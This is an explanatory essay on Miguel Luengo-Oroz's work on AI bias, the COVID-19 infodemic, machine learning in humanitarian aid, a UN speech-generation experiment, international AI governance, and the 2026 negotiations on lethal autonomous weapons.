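In *From Artificial Intelligence Bias to Inequality in the Time of COVID-19* (2021), published in Technology and Society, Luengo-Oroz and four colleagues asked who would lose from such faults. They listed four points at which bias can enter an AI system. One of their examples is a model that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and each of the four points could matter if a hospital used it in a region where tuberculosis is common.

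Bias can enter when developers frame the problem. A model that sorts patients into "COVID-19" and "healthy" may be adequate where few patients have any other lung disease, but a patient with tuberculosis fits neither category.

The data and labels are another source of bias. If the training images contain few cases of tuberculosis, the model has little chance to learn to distinguish it from COVID-19. Regions that cannot afford scanners contribute no images, and these are often the regions where tuberculosis is common.

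Developers then choose an algorithm and adjust its settings. If they choose whatever is most accurate overall on their own images, they aren't selecting for how well the model handles tuberculosis.

Finally, how people interpret the output depends on the expertise available. A radiologist who receives a flagged image can look again and notice the signs of tuberculosis, but staff at a clinic with no radiologist may treat the flag as the diagnosis.

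An invented example shows the combined effect. At the original hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients have COVID-19 and the rest have healthy lungs. The model flags 90 of the COVID-19 patients and 45 of the healthy ones, so two in three flags are correct and overall accuracy is 94.5 per cent. In the new region, 100 patients have COVID-19, 200 have tuberculosis and 700 are healthy. The model performs as before on the COVID-19 and healthy patients, but it also flags half of the tuberculosis patients, so only 90 of its 225 flags are correct. Overall accuracy is still 85.5 per cent, but it is 50 per cent for people with tuberculosis, 100 of whom may receive care for the wrong disease.

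This is why the Technology and Society article advises developers to ask "for whom the model is performing worst" instead of looking only at the average. This is the most practical advice in Luengo-Oroz's work on inequality, because developers can follow it without first settling what solidarity means. But they need to know which group each patient belongs to, and medical research often doesn't record this. The article cites a review of 1,518 COVID-19 studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, of which only six collected data on ethnicity. With so little data, researchers could rarely check whether a treatment or a model worked equally well across ethnic groups. Collecting more data creates a privacy risk. The article suggests reducing this risk through federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own records.

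The article bases its warning on examples and other people's studies. Luengo-Oroz and his colleagues did not measure a COVID-19 model's errors on tuberculosis patients, so the size of the harm in practice remains unknown.

### The infodemic

They also considered inequality in the infodemic, the flood of true and false information that accompanied the epidemic. Bullock and colleagues' review describes an analysis of eight million posts and comments on five platforms, which found that reliable and unreliable information spread in similar patterns, though users engaged less with unreliable information. But research on Twitter suggested that people may be more likely to share false claims because those claims are new.

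False information may do more harm to people who are already disadvantaged. Older people, minorities and people with little health education may be more susceptible to it, according to the Technology and Society article, and a history of mistreatment by doctors can give a community good reason to doubt official advice. AI tools for finding false claims worked mainly on Facebook, Twitter and online news, and in widely spoken languages such as English, Spanish and Arabic. Many people in poorer countries rely on radio, hear rumours in private conversations or speak languages that the software could not process, so the tools were likely to protect them least.

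### Is machine learning ready for humanitarian work?

Luengo-Oroz returned to the question of readiness in a joint paper with researchers from UNICEF, UNHCR and several universities. *Are machine learning technologies ready to be used for humanitarian work* (Sekara, Karsai and colleagues, 2023) argues that these technologies were not yet ready for large-scale use. The abstract of the 2024 journal version, *The Opportunities, Limitations, and Challenges in Using Machine Learning Technologies*, makes the same argument.

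Part of the problem is that governments and agencies collect survey data to inform officials, not to train software. Two surveys in the same country may define poverty differently, and many come without a map of the districts they describe, so researchers cannot easily match them to satellite images or phone records.

Models also transfer badly between places and times. One trained on mobile phone data from Rwanda did not work in Afghanistan, although a method first tried in five African countries did work when another team repeated it in the Philippines. Sekara and colleagues trained a model on one month of phone data to estimate poverty in Iraq, and its performance fell sharply over the next five months. An agency using such a model would have to keep collecting survey data to check it, which would remove part of the savings that made the model attractive.

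Their remaining concern, as in the bias article, is that an algorithm can be right 80 per cent of the time overall but only 10 per cent of the time in poor regions. This can happen if those regions supply a tenth of the cases and the algorithm is right about 88 per cent of the time elsewhere. Phone data can also leave out people without phones, and even a breakdown by region will not reveal that error. Sekara and colleagues want developers to report accuracy separately for groups such as rural and urban or poor and wealthy areas.

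There is little evidence on what aid organisations have done since. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 specialists between March and May 2025. The specialists' organisations used AI mostly for writing, internal work and data analysis. Uses central to their missions were still pilot projects under close human supervision. Eleven of the 15 specialists worked for environmental organisations and only three for humanitarian ones, so the findings can't be generalised to the whole aid sector, but they are consistent with the caution in the earlier papers.

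Ali and colleagues also describe a case in which acting on a forecast clearly helped. In 2020 the UN's humanitarian coordination office obtained $5.2 million two weeks before floods peaked in Bangladesh. It assisted more than 220,000 people before the flooding, and the whole operation cost about half as much per person as its 2019 response. Ali and colleagues do not say how much the forecast relied on AI, and early funding was at least as important as the prediction.

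The specialists said pilots failed to become ordinary practice because of scattered data, a lack of in-house experts, institutional inertia, ethical concerns and dependence on vendors. AI models have improved greatly since those interviews, but an aid agency with a better model still needs usable records and staff who can check the results. Dependence on vendors could even increase if a few companies own the best models.

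## What should the UN and its member states govern, and what about autonomous weapons?

While his colleagues at Global Pulse tested AI for aid agencies, Luengo-Oroz also looked at how people could misuse it. In *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements*, Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2019) examined how easily someone could imitate world leaders with a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. In his letter later that year, Luengo-Oroz called for international rules on AI, temporary bans on some uses and an agreement against autonomous weapons.

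### The speech experiment

Bullock and Luengo-Oroz took a small language model that had already learned general English from Wikipedia articles and trained it further on the English text of 7,507 speeches that leaders gave at the UN General Assembly between 1970 and 2015, split into 283,593 paragraphs. Because of the earlier training, the model could learn the diplomatic style from fairly little text. The further training took under 13 hours on rented processors and cost as little as $7.80. To produce a passage, they typed the beginning of a sentence and let the model continue for two to five sentences.

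On subjects that leaders often discuss, such as disarmament, the model wrote coherent text about 90 per cent of the time. Inflammatory passages took several attempts, and about 60 per cent were acceptable. The researchers judged the text themselves and did not test whether outside readers could tell it from real speeches.

The printed samples are less convincing than the percentages. In one, the United States and the Soviet Union sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union dissolved. In another, the researchers typed "Refugees are terrorists", and the model added a hostile clause but then returned to diplomatic phrases about humanitarian duty, so much of the hatred came from the prompt. Still, at a success rate of 60 per cent, a propagandist could delete the failures and would need fewer than two attempts on average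 for each usable passage.

Bullock and Luengo-Oroz worried most about combinations of techniques. Someone could generate a controversial speech, make a fake video of a leader delivering it at the General Assembly, and then generate news articles reporting it. The UN keeps an official record of speeches, but many people would not check it.

They recommended that researchers map the effects of these technologies on human rights and that institutions develop tools to monitor AI-generated content. They also recommended that institutions prepare countermeasures and scenarios for critical situations, including by teaching people to identify fake reports, and that governments, civil society and international organisations form alliances with technology companies and researchers.

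Anyone can now ask a chatbot for a complete speech in a chosen leader's style, in any major language, without training a model. Monitoring has become less useful because so much ordinary text is now also written with AI that detecting AI-written text no longer suggests deception. Preparing for critical situations has become more important, and Luengo-Oroz soon developed that idea further.

### A global AI emergency

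In the letter *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, Luengo-Oroz proposed that countries prepare for the declaration of global AI emergencies, in which the international community would help manage an AI crisis. His example was a country with a history of genocide where, on election day, thousands of deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of ethnic violence start circulating. He compared the declaration to those for global health emergencies and to investigations of human rights violations. The letter does not specify who would declare an emergency, at what threshold, or with what powers.

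In global health, the International Health Regulations settle each of these questions. A country must notify the WHO of a potentially serious event within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO's director-general consults an expert committee and decides whether the event is an emergency, meaning that it is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk by spreading across borders and may require a coordinated response. After declaring an emergency, the director-general can issue temporary recommendations, which countries can ignore.

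These rules would work badly for the election example. The WHO's committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, but videos posted on the morning of an election could cause killings by the evening. Contacts at the platforms, analysts who can examine a video and people who speak the local languages would have to be in place beforehand. The threshold would not fit either, because videos aimed at one country's voters may never spread abroad. The danger of mass violence would be a better threshold, though someone would have to judge it within hours.

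The problem is harder if the government does not want help. It could be spreading the videos itself, or dismiss genuine footage of its soldiers as a deepfake and ask the world to help suppress it. Luengo-Oroz's second comparison fits this case better, since the UN Human Rights Council can order an investigation by majority vote without the country's consent. But investigators usually report long after the violence. Only the Security Council can impose measures on an unwilling government, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

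The closest existing arrangement is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets the European Commission act in a crisis, defined as a serious threat to public security or public health in the Union. On the recommendation of a board of national regulators, the Commission can require the largest platforms to take measures for up to three months. The Act therefore settles who decides, on what grounds and with what powers. But it protects people in a market too valuable for the platforms to leave, and the country in Luengo-Oroz's example may have no such influence over them. Solidarity is therefore a reason to create a global version, which would give weaker countries a protection that Europe has arranged for itself.

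An emergency system also needs early warnings. In the preprint, Luengo-Oroz wanted international regulations to include a commitment "to notify" bias, attacks and unexpected behaviour in AI models used at global scale. The published letter changes this to a commitment "to address" them. The later wording requires more, but the two duties work best together. A regulator can check whether a company has reported a failure far more easily than whether it has done enough about it, and notification would also have given other countries time to react.

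### Human rights, social media and temporary bans

His remaining proposals follow from the solidarity principle's call for long-term assessment. He wanted countries to extend human rights to their "digital dimension" and to work on regulating global social media companies. He also suggested banning some technologies, possibly including facial recognition, until their effects on society and the need for regulation are clear.

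Luengo-Oroz's proposal to extend human rights is hard to assess because he names no new right. The Human Rights Council had already affirmed in 2012 that the rights people have offline also apply online. An extension would have to add a right, such as the right to know when software has made a decision about you, or provide a way to enforce existing rights. His call to regulate social media companies is equally general.

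The temporary ban is more definite. Normally a company may sell a product until someone shows it is harmful, but under a temporary ban it would have to wait until others understood the risks. This makes sense where the harm would be hard to reverse, for instance if a government built a system that could identify everyone at a protest. But it's difficult to learn how a technology affects society while nobody may use it. A workable ban would need to allow supervised trials and name the body that decides when to lift it. Otherwise, it could become permanent by default, or end as soon as a company's lobbyists declared the effects clear.

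In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, made a similar call for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, to last until safeguards were in place. Her call was not binding. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and has restricted how police use live facial recognition in public places. Unlike the moratorium Bachelet proposed, these rules have no planned end.

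### What has the UN built?

The UN itself has mostly created bodies that collect evidence and hold discussions. The plan for these bodies came from *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad* (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The advisory body examined seven prominent AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, took part in every one, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel, partly modelled on the one for climate change, and a regular policy dialogue open to all member states. It also recommended a global AI fund, a network to help countries build expertise, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

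In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Its task is to summarise research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The first report was due in time for the first Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The second is planned for New York in 2027. The Dialogue is a place for governments and others to compare approaches and discuss cooperation.

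Both bodies could serve some of the purposes Luengo-Oroz had in mind. Countries without AI researchers of their own can use the panel's reports to question what companies claim, and countries that weren't invited to the earlier initiatives have a seat at the Dialogue. However, the panel assesses AI in general, whereas Luengo-Oroz wanted an assessment before each deployment. Neither body has the authority to declare an emergency, require a company to report a failure or delay a model's release. The reports of the climate panel, the AI panel's closest model, have shaped what governments accept as fact, but governments still had to negotiate every limit on emissions separately.

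Luengo-Oroz and the UN drew on common sources, so these similarities are not evidence that he influenced the UN's plans. His letter cites *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, the 2019 report of a UN panel on digital cooperation, and the Secretary-General's roadmap responding to that report was the first to propose the advisory body. The letter and the advisory body's report both mention leaving nobody behind, which is the motto of the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals for 2030 that UN member states adopted in 2015.

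The General Assembly limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. Governments discuss weapons elsewhere.

### Luengo-Oroz on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Luengo-Oroz's published statements on these weapons are very short. In the letter, he lists "agreeing on bans for lethal autonomous weapons" among the international policies that long-term thinking requires. In the preprint, he counts the advancement of these weapons among the harms that people had already witnessed, and says that AI can be trustworthy and still target a weapon that causes civilian casualties. Autonomous weapons appear once in the speech paper, in a list of risks.

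Ashoka introduced its interview with Luengo-Oroz as a conversation about why "outsourcing the moral responsibilities of AI is not an option". That view is consistent with a ban on autonomous weapons, but the words are Ashoka's and concern AI in general. In these texts, he does not say which weapons a ban should cover, whether defensive systems would be exempt, or how anyone would check that countries complied.

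His remark about trustworthy AI is still relevant to the dispute because some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that they could make fewer mistakes than soldiers. In an invented example, an army with human operators carries out 100 strikes, and 10 per cent hit the wrong target. With autonomous weapons the error rate falls to 3 per cent, but the army can now afford, and carries out, 1,000 strikes, so the number of wrong targets hit rises from 10 to 30. Even a weapon that never missed would kill civilians if commanders chose the wrong targets or accepted the deaths. The same is true of a guided missile, though, so the remark supports limits on the use of force but not a separate ban on autonomous weapons.

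### Ban, regulate or rely on existing law?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a moral argument that applies specifically to autonomy. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that an algorithm should not determine life-and-death decisions and that better technology cannot fix this. On this view, the weapon is wrong even if it makes no errors, because no person has considered whether this particular human being should die. Critics can answer that an artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not consider individual victims either. But the crew has at least decided to attack that place at that time, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack or when. Data on accuracy won't settle how much this difference matters morally, because that is a question of values.

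Another argument is that autonomous weapons make it hard to hold anyone accountable. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to destroy vehicles and it attacks an ambulance. The commander did not choose the ambulance, and the programmers may have finished their work years earlier without intending any such attack. A court would find it hard to convict either of a war crime, which generally requires intent or knowledge. Those who consider existing law sufficient reply that the commander is responsible for the decision to launch. Hinds also says that commanders remain accountable, since one cannot hold a machine to account. The disagreement is about whether the commander can predict reasonably well what the weapon will attack. If so, a court can assign blame under existing law. A commander who launches the weapon without being able to predict this risks civilians' lives.

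Supporters of a treaty also fear the weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some of them. This weakens Luengo-Oroz's comparison with nuclear technology. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty works partly because bomb material is scarce and inspectors can measure it. But a software update may be enough to make a remotely controlled drone autonomous, and an inspector looking at the aircraft would see no difference.

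Opponents of a ban can argue that if nobody can verify compliance, a country that gives up the weapons may face an enemy that has kept them. They can also argue that the laws of war already require attackers using any weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A complete ban would also have to deal with systems that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

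The leading proposal, which the ICRC has made since 2021, is to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to regulate the rest. Those would need human supervision and limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of use. The rules would ban a drone that hunts people but still allow a ship's missile defence. This addresses the cases where the moral objection is strongest and seems the most sensible reading of Luengo-Oroz's "bans", though it does not solve the problem of verification.

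The best precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army used them widely. Countries agreed to it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. But blinding lasers offered little military advantage, so the major powers lost almost nothing by giving them up, which is clearly not true of autonomous drones. Volpi Hiebert writes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the United States, China and Russia all want AI weapons for the advantage they bring. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its successor, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign.

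### How the 2026 talks ended

In 2023 the parties to the convention asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that by September 2026 more than 70 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. On 5 September all 128 parties agreed on a text defining the weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

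Support was also broad outside the expert group. At the General Assembly, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

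However, the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. On 21 November the delegates announced a compromise. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding.

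Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Ziegler (2026), in the Swiss news report *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, names the United States among the opponents. Both accounts can be true, since either country could have stopped the proposal alone.

Participants also disagreed about what they had achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, described the result as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Drafting an instrument does go further than listing its elements, but the parties have made no progress since 2023 on whether the rules will be binding. Guterres, who had wanted a binding deal in 2026, leaves office at the end of the year.

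Countries that want a ban could negotiate one without the major powers, as countries did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 after talks under the same convention had produced only weaker rules. Most of the world joined the mine ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and several European countries that border Russia or Belarus have recently left it because they fear an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise make them harder to buy and more shameful to use, but it would not bind the countries furthest ahead in building them.
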